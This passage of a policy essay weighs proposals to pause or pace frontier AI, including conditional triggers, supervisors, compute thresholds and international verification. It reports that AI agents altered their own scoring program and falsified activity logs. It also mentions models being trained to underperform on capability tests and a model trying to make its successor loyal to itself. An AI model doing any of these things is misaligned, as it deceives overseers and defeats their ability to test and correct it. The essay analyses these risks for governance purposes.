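- **It is easier to explain.** This is a big advantage for public campaigns, which may get about five words to make their case.
- **It is easier to implement correctly.** The participant gave this little weight, because governments routinely enforce far more complicated rules.
- **It is harder to game.** This might matter in the long run, but the leading companies seemed to care at least somewhat about safety and so were unlikely to cheat soon.
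- **It is less likely to start too late.** A low enough trigger could make that risk tiny.

Events since then have weakened the answer about gaming, because models, and not only companies, can cheat on tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A pause that depended on such tests could start months late or not at all. Lawmakers could instead use training compute as the trigger, which a model can't manipulate, but this cruder measure would also stop some harmless models.

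Supporters of an early pause stress that a halt takes time to arrange. This is also true of a conditional pause, which works only if legislators write the rule and inspectors learn to enforce it well before anyone needs it.

### The politics of asking for less

Some people who would welcome a halt still think campaigners shouldn't ask for one. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, takes his model from opponents of new housing, who rarely say they are against houses but say new ones should be affordable, suit the neighbours and spare wildlife. If no developer can meet these conditions, nothing gets built. Campaigners for rural England helped to shape the country's planning system this way in the 1940s, and Clare says it still grants permission to build only sparingly.

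Clare thinks these campaigners are wrong about housing, but he wants people who worry about AI to learn from them. Under the approach he suggests, governments would require independent audits, ethics reviews, published risk reports and compensation for workers displaced by AI. Companies would have to prove their models safe before releasing them, and perhaps before training them. He expects politicians to find this easier to accept than a halt, and he thinks it is closer to what most worried people want, which is safe progress.

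Like a requirement for safety cases, such rules could stop development without any politician having to vote for a halt. But because they are indirect, voters might believe the government had dealt with the danger and stop pressing for more, and companies might learn to satisfy the auditors without making their models much safer.

Public support for regulation and for a pause may differ less than Clare's argument suggests. Survey researchers who replied to Clare asked whether a body like the Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI, and 70 percent of respondents said yes while 21 percent said no. They estimated that a pause on AI research would also have majority support, with 51 percent of Americans in favor and 25 percent opposed.

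Housing may also be a poor comparison. Builders are much less powerful than AI companies, and no government fears that a rival will overtake it in housing. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops attacked the technologies openly and won in many places. A blunt demand can make a milder one look reasonable. Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group, demanded net-zero emissions by 2025, and some observers credit it with helping to make the government's 2050 target mainstream.

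Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, doubts that calls for an AI pause help moderates in this way. He was responding to a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on building data centres. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole idea within hours instead of offering a gentler version. Leicht expects other legislators to do the same, because condemning a pause is an easy way to show that they aren't against technology. He also points out that support from the left and right edges of Congress rarely produces the 60 votes a bill usually needs in the Senate. Leicht thinks a pause weakened by compromise would be worse than none, unlike a weakened climate law, which still reduces emissions somewhat.

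Leicht's alternative has three stages. Governments would first require transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and hire people who can use the information. They would then build up a closely supervised market of independent assessors. Finally, they would write narrow rules for the problems the assessors find. Leicht thinks governments could put this in place within months to years. His approach is close to Lindblom's method, since each stage supplies the knowledge needed for the next.

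*contra leicht on ai pauses* replies that people propose a pause because they already consider measures like these inadequate. Leicht's political points don't resolve this objection. A legislature may be far more likely to pass his first stage than a pause, but if the danger is as near as pause supporters believe, it could arrive before the third stage. Counting Senate votes therefore can't settle the disagreement, which is partly about how soon AI will become dangerous.

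### Who could stop a laboratory

Incremental rules eventually need someone who can order a company to stop. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had described who outside the company could give that order. They want laboratories, and everyone who funds, regulates or uses frontier AI, to answer three questions in public. The first is who inside the organisation can say no, and who is accountable for saying yes. The second is who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

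A good answer would name a person, give a date and include a number that outsiders can measure. It would also describe a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or admit that nobody has. The plan begins with publication, moves to a contract and leaves the law for last:

| Stage | What happens | Who must agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A laboratory records its decisions and publishes who can stop what, how long it takes to build and check each model, and what it must finish before the next step | Nobody else | It forces no one to stop |
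| Contract | An independent supervisor inside the laboratory can halt certain actions | A minimum number of laboratories | A laboratory can withdraw or move its work |
| Law | The state adds licences, compulsory reporting and penalties | A legislature | It applies only within one country's borders |

The supervisor would have more power than the evaluators Amodei has promised to admit. Bank supervisors don't depend on the bank for their pay, and they can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish can do none of this. Under the proposed contract, laboratories would pay into a common fund controlled by an independent body. The supervisor could stop a training run above a compute threshold, the release of a model above a stated level of ability, or the use of autonomous agents outside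 a closed test environment.

Rosenbacke and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX to show why a supervisor's independence matters. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing check its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people. Amodei wants to model AI regulation on the same agency, but his plan avoids the most obvious form of this mistake by requiring a qualified third party to test each model. A tester who relies on the company for payment or access could still become too lenient.

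The two published times, for building and for checking, are meant as warning signs. A laboratory creates what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt when it trains a new model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. Each laboratory would therefore say in advance which checks it must complete before moving on. If a contract made that commitment binding, it would amount to a conditional pause, triggered by unfinished checks even if no test had yet shown danger.

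To support starting small, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected 50 older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all began as one rule applied at one point. The list shows that a large system can grow from a small start, but not how often this happens, because safeguards that never grew would probably not be on it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A contract binds only those who sign it, and is weakest when years of work are at stake. They think it would bind willing companies while governments wrote the law, but that lasting oversight needs a statute. The supervisor would still depend on the laboratory for access, and often for expertise. None of this would help against a system that acts faster than a person can respond. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have some stake in the kind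 of record-keeping they propose.

### Years for a law, months for a model

The main difficulty with all these plans is that AI can advance faster than legislators act. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei writes that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In June 2026 he worried that governments' first measures were already at least a year behind. His own proposals illustrate the problem. He supported disclosure laws in 2025, wanted compulsory testing by June 2026, and by September wanted companies to slow down as well. Legislators who had started on his June proposal would still have been drafting it when he decided it was not enough.

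This kind of delay badly weakens Lindblom's method, which depends on officials learning from one step before they take the next. If a law takes effect after companies have replaced the models it was written for, officials learn mostly about models that no longer matter.

A legislature could write a law that tightens automatically. It could pass ordinary testing rules now and include a halt that takes effect, without a second vote, if a model shows a danger sign specified in the law. Stock exchanges similarly suspend trading when prices fall by an amount that officials chose while markets were calm. A law with a built-in halt may also be easier to pass than an immediate pause, since its main burden would come later, if at all.

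But somebody still has to define the danger sign, measure it and decide whether a model has shown it. Companies close to the limit would have reason to dispute the measurement or lobby for a higher limit. Amodei's experience with fixed lists suggests that legislators could also choose the wrong danger sign and leave out a more serious one, in which case an automatic rule would not save time.

Governments could deal with that uncertainty by giving an agency wide powers in advance. Another contributor to the 2023 debate proposed an American regulator that would license frontier models, using a mix of training compute, cost and predicted ability to decide which ones needed a licence. The agency could change those criteria without waiting for Congress, and would quickly exempt plainly harmless systems such as weather models. In an emergency it could order one company to stop, or declare a general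 moratorium, which the president and then Congress would have to confirm. This would be much faster than new legislation, but it would require a great deal of trust in the regulator, and other participants doubted that the agency would distinguish safe models from dangerous ones well enough.

Companies could also act before new laws are passed. A laboratory can publish its decision records within days, and companies can sign contracts without new legislation. But legislation may be slow to follow, as it was in the banking history that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. New York's banks set up a clearing house in 1853, which examined its members and could suspend or expel those that failed. Congress did not create the Federal Reserve until 1913.

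Pacing addresses the delay by slowing AI development until the rules can catch up. A company can start on its own, but under Amodei's plan wider pacing needs government help at home and agreements abroad, so it depends on the same slow institutions. Amodei hopes these institutions will move faster than usual now that the risks are visible and the public is alarmed. Legislators might pass one law quickly during a burst of political attention, but step-by-step regulation needs several.

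## The case that a pause would not hold, or would do harm

Some people oppose a pause on frontier AI because they don't think advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify one. Others accept that it could kill or disempower everyone, but expect a pause to collapse or do more harm than good. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) addresses its argument only to people who accept the danger. It asks everyone else what they would think of restraint if they changed their minds about the danger, and what it would take to change them. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but gives his own views in the paper.

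Carlsmith argues that if humanity can survive some realistic futures only by slowing down, then anyone who rules out slowing down is planning to die in those futures. This is a strong argument for being able to stop, but a weaker one for any particular pause, which might fail even if it is badly needed.

Even a pause that worked perfectly would delay safe superintelligence, which might prevent many of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year (0.75 percent of the world's population). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose calculation Carlsmith discusses, concludes that people alive today would gain from a delay of a few years at most. His result depends on how quickly the danger falls during the delay, not on how high it was at the start.

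Carlsmith also takes future generations into account. He puts the chance of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at 0.1 percent a year. On his figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore favours a multi-year delay in an ideal world, but warns campaigners against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before the delay ends.

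### Rivals would catch up

Governments can't stop everyone at once, and American opponents of a pause usually point to China. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of AI development, estimated in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months. It thinks China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted.

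If American companies paused, China would need longer than the present gap to catch up, because much of its progress depends on American work. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and use algorithms that Americans discovered. During a pause, they would have less to copy.

The AI Futures Project still thinks the United States should slow down, even alone, for these reasons:

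- **China might do the same.** Its government also wants AI development to go safely, so the two countries could end up restraining themselves without a treaty.
- **Officials would learn how to do it.** That experience would help if an international agreement became possible later.
- **The United States could start again.** It could speed up if China were about to take the lead.
- **Speed helps thieves too.** American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after they built one. If they slowed down and improved their security, they might end up with a larger lead.

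People who worry mainly about China should find the argument about theft most persuasive, because if it is right, racing does not protect America's lead. The plan to resume development if China starts catching up is less reassuring, because American officials would have to notice in time, and companies would then restart work in the kind of hurry that a pause is meant to prevent.

A year is also short. In one worked example, the AI Futures Project supposes that development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful American regulation in this example cuts the risk to around 40 percent while keeping the country ahead of China. That is a large improvement, but no regulator would accept the remaining risk in any other industry. Some of the group's members think that starting to slow down aggressively now would clearly help, while others expect little or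 no benefit yet.

Carlsmith questions whether rivals have to race at all. People often describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. He gives an example, with invented numbers, in which that isn't so:

| What happens | Chance of extinction | Who shapes the future if humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| You build superintelligence first | 50% | You |
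| Your rival builds it first | 60% | Your rival |
| Neither of you rushes | 10% | Something in between |

If your rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. But if your rival holds back, racing means swapping a 90 percent chance of a shared future for a 50 percent chance of one you control. If extinction is valued at zero, that swap makes sense only when you value the future you control more than 1.8 times as much as the shared one.

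Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt. Each side wants to hold back if the other will, so a government that assumes its rival will cheat can cause it to cheat. The comparison fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, since that government will race regardless. It also assumes that each side can tell what the other is doing.

### Chips and ideas would pile up

A ban on large training runs would not stop manufacturers from making better chips or researchers from finding more efficient methods. These improvements would accumulate while the ban lasted, and companies could use all of them on the day it ended. People call this build-up an overhang.

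One contributor to the 2023 online debate about pausing pointed out that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. Algorithms have improved faster. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

If both trends continued through a pause of two and a half years, chips would provide twice as much compute per dollar, and each operation would achieve about 13 times as much. A company with an unchanged budget could then train, in one step, a model that would have needed about 27 times as much compute as that budget could buy when the pause began.

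The 2023 contributor thought such sudden jumps accounted for almost all the risk of catastrophe. When models improve gradually, researchers can find a fault in one generation and correct it before the next, and can use models they already trust to help check new ones. After a jump, they may have no time to correct faults. Governments could soften the jump by lifting the ban in stages, but the contributor doubted they would manage a careful timetable.

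Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was more sympathetic to a pause but had a related fear. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI, stop building the most useful chips and stop looking for better algorithms. He worried that campaigners would instead get a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that let companies keep buying chips and improving finished models. If the ban then ended, perhaps because people decided the campaigners had "cried wolf", progress could be much faster than before and the international race more intense.

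Karnofsky didn't think every partial pause would turn out this way. He described two American versions, and stressed that he had little confidence in either judgement:

- **Probably good:** Congress bans training runs larger than today's until there is a convincing scientific way to limit the risks, and the public broadly supports the ban.
- **Bad:** A president imposes a pause by executive order, enforcement is patchy, and the next president from the other party is likely to cancel it.

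Neither version restricts chips or algorithms, so both would create an overhang. They differ mainly in whether the pause would last and whether other countries would take it seriously. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Supporters of a pause have a good reply to the simplest form of the overhang argument. Chips and algorithms would have improved without a pause too, so a jump at the end would mostly bring AI to the level it would already have reached. The world would still have had the extra years, although progress would have been less gradual. Chips and algorithms would probably also improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and companies would have less reason to buy chips. The overhang argument is therefore strongest against a short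 pause that ends abruptly and that nobody has used to prepare.

Governments could also try to limit how much potential for rapid AI progress builds up during a pause. The AI Futures Project suggests a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to run models for outside users, leaving none for training. Companies might still stockpile training data, and engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

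The group expects more unused compute to build up under an international agreement, which could last much longer. It calls this compute "dry tinder" because a collapse of the agreement could set off very fast AI progress. As a safeguard, it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Carlsmith mentions a similar idea, in which countries deliberately build approved data centres where a rival could attack them if the agreement broke down.

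To avoid an overhang, a government needs a broader measure than the ban on large training runs that most proposals describe. Restricting chip production would address the problem more directly, but it would also turn chipmakers and their investors against the pause, making it harder to adopt.

### Safety research needs frontier models

Engineers rarely get a complicated system right on the first try, so they build it, watch how it fails and fix it. The 2023 contributor who warned of sudden jumps also argued that a pause would interrupt this process for AI, because safety researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which companies could already control fairly well.

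The contributor cited the years before 2020 as evidence. Researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study then, so they mostly wrote theory, and in the contributor's view little of it helped with later models. A pause might bring back those conditions. Officials might also insist on approving each safety experiment in case it made models more capable. Many experiments would, because safety and capabilities research overlap. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models both better behaved and much more useful.

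Karnofsky, by contrast, thought researchers could already learn "a huge amount" by studying the same models, and that even a modest step beyond them might be dangerous. A halt on training would leave existing models available, so it would not put researchers back where they were before 2020.

Events since then support Karnofsky's position. Researchers don't need a stronger model to investigate why OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 2026, and even Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, now sees great value in extra time with current models. The objection is still somewhat persuasive against a very long pause, because researchers would eventually learn less from the same models, and stronger ones may fail in new ways.

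How much a pause hurts safety research also depends on what it permits. Carlsmith wants any restraint to leave room for research on real AI systems, and especially for AI that does safety research, because human researchers are few and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent supporters of a halt, would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve the problem later. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade.

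The AI Futures Project proposes a way to protect safety research while slowing other AI work. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research, starting at about 5 percent and perhaps rising to 25 percent, and publish the results and almost all of the code. A company that secretly used this compute to make its models more capable would have to share the discovery with its competitors, so it would gain little by cheating. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models.

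The group proposes this scheme as part of its plan for slowing AI down, not for its simplest form of pause, in which all compute goes to customers. The group would like to allow safety research during a pause too, but says that distinguishing it from other research would complicate the rule. The easiest pause to enforce would therefore do the most harm to safety research.

### A lasting pause would need worldwide policing

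A short pause could rely on frontier training still needing huge data centres. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023; not Peter Barnett, the MIRI researcher who examined the drawbacks of delay) considers what would happen if a pause lasted for decades. He estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that society holds back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

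Governments sometimes extend temporary halts, as Germany did with its 2011 nuclear moratorium. They might extend an AI pause, even if nobody had planned to, because companies couldn't prove that their models were safe, because people feared for their jobs, or because governments feared the jump in capabilities that would follow when they lifted it.

Enforcement would get harder every year. Matthew Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ operations cost about $1 million in 2023, and thinks that much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He calculates that even if a worldwide ban on chipmaking raised prices by 1,000 percent, further progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Algorithms improve largely through small experiments and published papers, so governments would have to police what people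 write to stop that improvement.

Any country that broke the pause might become enormously rich. Matthew Barnett compares this with tax havens, which governments have failed to eliminate even though most governments lose revenue to them. He concludes that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a pause for more than a few decades. He would accept such a state if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that. The contributor who warned about overhang agreed that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny.

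Another participant in the debate replied that ordinary regulation has stifled whole fields without anything of the kind, and with little change to the rest of life. In the United States, no nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its requirements until new plants became unprofitable. Rules and public disapproval have also nearly stopped the genetic modification of human embryos and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines.

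The participant also doubted that a banned field simply moves abroad. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few places that took decades to develop, and countries that ignore international rules rarely attract the best researchers. American nuclear regulation seems to have slowed reactor research worldwide.

These examples show that a government can suppress a technology at home without a police state, but they give less reason to expect that other countries will stop too. Other countries kept building reactors with older designs, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned one. The potential profits from AI are also far larger than those from most of these technologies, and anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can send it across a border in minutes.

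The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Matthew Barnett himself names American nuclear power as a model for how strict rules might halt AI, and most of the historical examples cover about 50 years. The main question is how long a pause has to last. The prospect of a police state is a poor reason to refuse researchers a pause if they need only five years, but over fifty years training could become cheap enough that ordinary regulation would no longer work.

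Carlsmith worries about concentrated power for a different reason. Within a country, a regulator can approve a technology without owning it, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. Hostile countries have no neutral body to do the same job. Governments might therefore merge their AI projects, or one country might use military superiority to stop everyone else. Either way, a few people could end up controlling both the rules and the most powerful AI. He admits that unrestrained development might also concentrate power, in companies as well as governments, and he doesn't claim to know which danger is greater.

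### What an international halt would have to verify

A group of mostly independent researchers, one of them from PauseAI, has described the machinery that a worldwide halt would need. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call it a "Compute Pause Button". It would prevent training runs above a compute threshold, which experts would lower as algorithms improved. In general terms, inspectors would have to answer four questions:

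- **How many advanced chips are there?** Chip factories would register and report their output. Inspectors would also track the specialised machines that make chips, so that nobody could equip a secret factory.
- **Where are they?** Each chip would have its own identifier and a record of its owners, which customs officers and auditors could check.
- **Who is using them?** Cloud companies would verify their large customers' identities and purposes, much as banks do to prevent money laundering.
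- **What are they computing?** Someone would have to confirm that no training run had passed the threshold.

The last question is the hardest, because a chip looks the same from outside whatever it is calculating. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider several ways to limit training through the chips themselves, and none was both secure and ready when they wrote:

| Method | Time needed | Main weakness |
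|---|---|---|
| A tamper-proof module that counts operations and stops the chip at a limit | Several years of research | A developer could split one large run into many small ones |
| A software licence that lets a chip do a fixed amount of work before it needs renewal | Up to a year | A well-funded government could alter the software or forge a licence |
| Limits on how quickly chips can exchange data, or on how many can work together | Under a year | Google DeepMind has trained models well with about a hundredth of the usual data exchange |

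Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore combine these methods with inspections, including surprise visits that one country could request in another. They take the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model because its inspectors uncovered undeclared nuclear facilities in Iran. Inspectors can expose a violation, but other governments still have to respond. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003 and went on to build weapons. The researchers acknowledge that their design assumes political will and international cooperation that may not exist.

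Algorithms would be harder to check than chips, because research needs no factory or power station that inspectors could find. Carlsmith calculates that if algorithms keep improving at the present rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. At the fastest rate that Peter Barnett cites, the project with a tenth of the compute would need about seven months. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, but AI that does research could speed it up again.

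Governments could look for secret research as well as secret chips, but Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require much more frightening than chip inspections. He thinks controlling compute alone could make a large coalition of countries reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building world-ending AI, but he is much less hopeful that it would work for decades.

Ending the halt safely could be harder still. Before an international body approved a new model, its experts would need to see how the model worked. Each government would suspect the others' experts of spying, and the leading country would have the most to lose. Countries could avoid this problem by sharing their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage, and any secret project would gain from whatever leaked. Governments therefore have a reason to prefer a halt with no procedure for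 approving new models, and such a halt might never end.

Preparation would make a halt much less disruptive. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could order a domestic pause with little preparation. An international pause arranged in a hurry might require each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could yet prove what the chips were doing.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

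The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments promised a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a session due in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating.

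The White House's name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", makes them sound more ambitious than they are. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government's statement calls the talks an AI dialogue. Both governments' statements commit the two countries to "exchange views".

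Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement covers how armed forces use AI, not how companies train it. A channel for incidents could help after something goes wrong, but it wouldn't require either country to disclose how many chips it has or let inspectors into its data centres.

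## Is a blunt rule simpler to write and enforce?

Krueger's claim that a stop is easier to enforce than a list of permissions raises an older question in legal theory. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard economist and law professor, compared two ways of writing a law. Lawmakers can write a rule that specifies in advance what is forbidden, such as driving faster than 55 miles an hour, or a standard that forbids driving at an excessive speed and leaves courts to decide in each case what was excessive.

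A rule such as a speed limit costs more to write, because someone has to work out the right limit beforehand. A standard such as "drive safely" costs more to apply, because drivers have to guess what a court would think and courts have to work out an answer in each case. The total cost of either law is F + cn, where F is the fixed cost of writing it, c the cost per case and n the number of cases. Since a rule has a higher F and a lower c, it is cheaper overall only if enough cases arise.

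Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency spends $20 million writing a precise rule for AI training runs and $100,000 checking each run against it. A general standard requiring safe training costs $2 million to write, but experts and lawyers spend $1 million per run deciding whether it was met. The two would cost the same at 20 runs. The standard would be cheaper for 10 runs, at $12 million against $21 million, and the rule would be cheaper for 100 runs, at $30 million against $102 million.

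Frontier AI is near the low end of this range. If five companies can afford frontier training and each does it once or twice a year, the agency has five to ten cases a year. On cost alone, it should probably prefer a standard. Kaplow similarly argued that detailed hazardous waste rules make sense for chemicals that dry cleaners throw away every day, but are wasteful for a substance that people use rarely and in widely varying conditions.

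Rules have an advantage over standards when decisions must be quick or harm could be irreversible. Courts usually apply a standard after the event and rely on the threat of a penalty to deter carelessness. That threat is too weak if the harm could exceed everything the company owns, and a penalty is no use if the damage can't be repaired. An agency can instead apply a standard before training starts, as it does when it grants a licence, but each decision takes time. If judging a model takes six months and developers train a new one every six to twelve, the agency will constantly hold developers up or fall behind them. With a rule, an official can check a planned training run against a numerical limit in an afternoon.

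Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are simple and standards complicated. A tax code is a set of rules and can fill thousands of pages. The 2023 open letter's call to halt systems "more powerful than GPT-4" was a standard, though it sounds like a rule, because it gave no measure of power and someone would have had to judge each new model. Drafters can turn a pause into a rule by setting a numerical threshold, but they then have to find the right one.

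Two other economists, Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, gave a different reason for crude rules in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* (2001). Economists often recommend taxing a harmful activity, since people can then continue it where the benefits are large. But a tax collector has to measure how much of it each person does, and people can hide some of it. A limit on the activity itself is often easier to police. For example, a warden who finds a fishing boat at sea in the closed season doesn't need to weigh the catch to establish a violation. A crude rule may therefore work better than a more accurate one that the government can't enforce.

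This favours a pause if inspectors can spot a forbidden training run as easily as the warden spots a boat.

### Four designs, from crude to fine

Inspection gets harder as rules get more detailed, as the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing American companies show. The group proposed four designs and would have the government start with the simplest, then move to more demanding ones as it gained experience. The government would use either minimum shares or an age limit on models, but not both.

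| Design | What an inspector checks | What stays a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| All compute goes to external inference | Whether any chips are doing something else | Whether a customer's work is genuine |
| Minimum shares, such as 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research | How much compute each use gets, and whether the company has published its safety work | Which code may stay secret, and when to change the shares |
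| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | When each model finished training, and what people use newer models for | What counts as AI research |
| A ceiling on risk, such as 1% a month | The company's models, safeguards and plans | Nearly everything, because the risk is an estimate |

An inspector enforcing the all-inference rule is in much the same position as the fishing warden, since any training run is a violation. A company could still try to evade the rule by having a friendly customer generate training data with its model and sell the best results back. It could also save customers' conversations and train on them later. The group would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything saved from customers' use. It thinks interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce these bans if the penalties were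 harsh, but it would prefer auditors with the access of a privileged employee.

Under a rule that sets minimum shares of compute, inspectors would have to check how companies account for their compute. In the group's example, 5 percent is left for capabilities research. If a company disguised another 5 percent as customer work, the customers' share would hardly change, but the compute for capabilities research would double. The group also assumes that safety research would improve capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so even an honest company would make more progress on capabilities than its 5 percent share alone would allow.

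The duty to publish safety research spares auditors most arguments about what counts as safety, but they would still have to judge some exceptions. A company could withhold code that reveals a model's architecture and ask the auditors to let it withhold more. The government would also have to decide when to change the shares. The group suggests measuring how fast models improve, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of cheating.

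Under the age limit, auditors can easily check when a model finished training, but they must also determine how people use newer models. An engineer might use a new model to fix billing software and model-training code on the same day. The group thinks auditors could learn to distinguish these uses with practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

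Unusually for such a simple rule, the age limit has a greater effect when AI is improving faster. Companies lose little by using old models if models change little in nine months, but they lose a great deal if AI research is speeding itself up, which is when a slowdown matters most. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly should therefore mind the rule less. The limit also delays when a new model could sabotage research or shape its successor, and the public would probably get to use a model before it could help build the next one. Fixed compute shares work less well in this respect because most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still relatively weak.

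Officials would have to do much more under the risk ceiling. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over some future period would cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average. The group offers 1 percent a month as an example of a limit. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent. The Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is roughly 14,000 times as much per hour, and the outcome would be far worse. The group acknowledges that its limit is enormous, but thinks even this might be extremely hard to meet when AI is changing so fast.

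The group still considers a risk ceiling the best design if officials can run it well, because it is the only one of the four that directly rewards a company for being safer. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. The company should withdraw the model and wait until it has a fix, which a risk ceiling would require but a compute share would not. A risk ceiling would also give companies a reason to use less efficient but safer methods.

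Nobody can prove an assessor's risk estimate wrong, so companies would press for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Outside assessors have already examined frontier companies, but the example the group cites, an assessment by the evaluation nonprofit METR, gave no numerical estimate of risk.

These designs support the view that blunt rules are easier to enforce, although the group wrote them in about a week and presents them as tentative. The group wants the government to test the designs before it needs them. Nobody yet knows whether auditors can keep up with thousands of staff and far more AI agents, and a trial would show whether they can.

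### How a compute threshold loses force

A compute threshold is one of the bluntest rules available, but, as Peter Barnett warned, better algorithms would force governments to keep lowering it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year, near the low end of the range Barnett cites. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train when a law passed would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, officials would have to halve it every four to five months.

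Starting with a lower threshold adds little time. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. That is a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, but at Ho and colleagues' rate, the difference adds only about 15 months. The pause would end once the new federal department was staffed and had written its rules, which could easily take longer than that.

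Evidence from Anthropic suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations is already too high for a pause. In December 2026, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. A ban on training runs above the threshold would have let Anthropic train most of them. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. A regulator therefore could not rely on those estimates and would need the company's own records.

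A regulator who keeps lowering the threshold will catch many more developers. At Matthew Barnett's estimate of 2023 prices, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $100 million, and a run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ would cost less than $3 million. Chips are also getting cheaper, so within two years the regulator would go from supervising a few giant companies to supervising many universities and start-ups. Those developers would have good reason to complain, especially if their models were harmless.

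Frequent revision also removes much of a rule's cost advantage. In the earlier example, ten training runs a year for four years would cost $24 million under the rule and $42 million under the standard. But if officials had to repeat the $20 million of preparatory work every year, the rule would cost $84 million. Revising a number should be cheaper than choosing it the first time, but someone still has to measure how far algorithms have improved.

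Legislators can give an agency the power to make these revisions. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations but lets the secretary of energy propose another definition by rule, according to a Congress Docket summary. Congress would have to approve the change, which protects against an overeager official but makes it hard to revise the number every few months.

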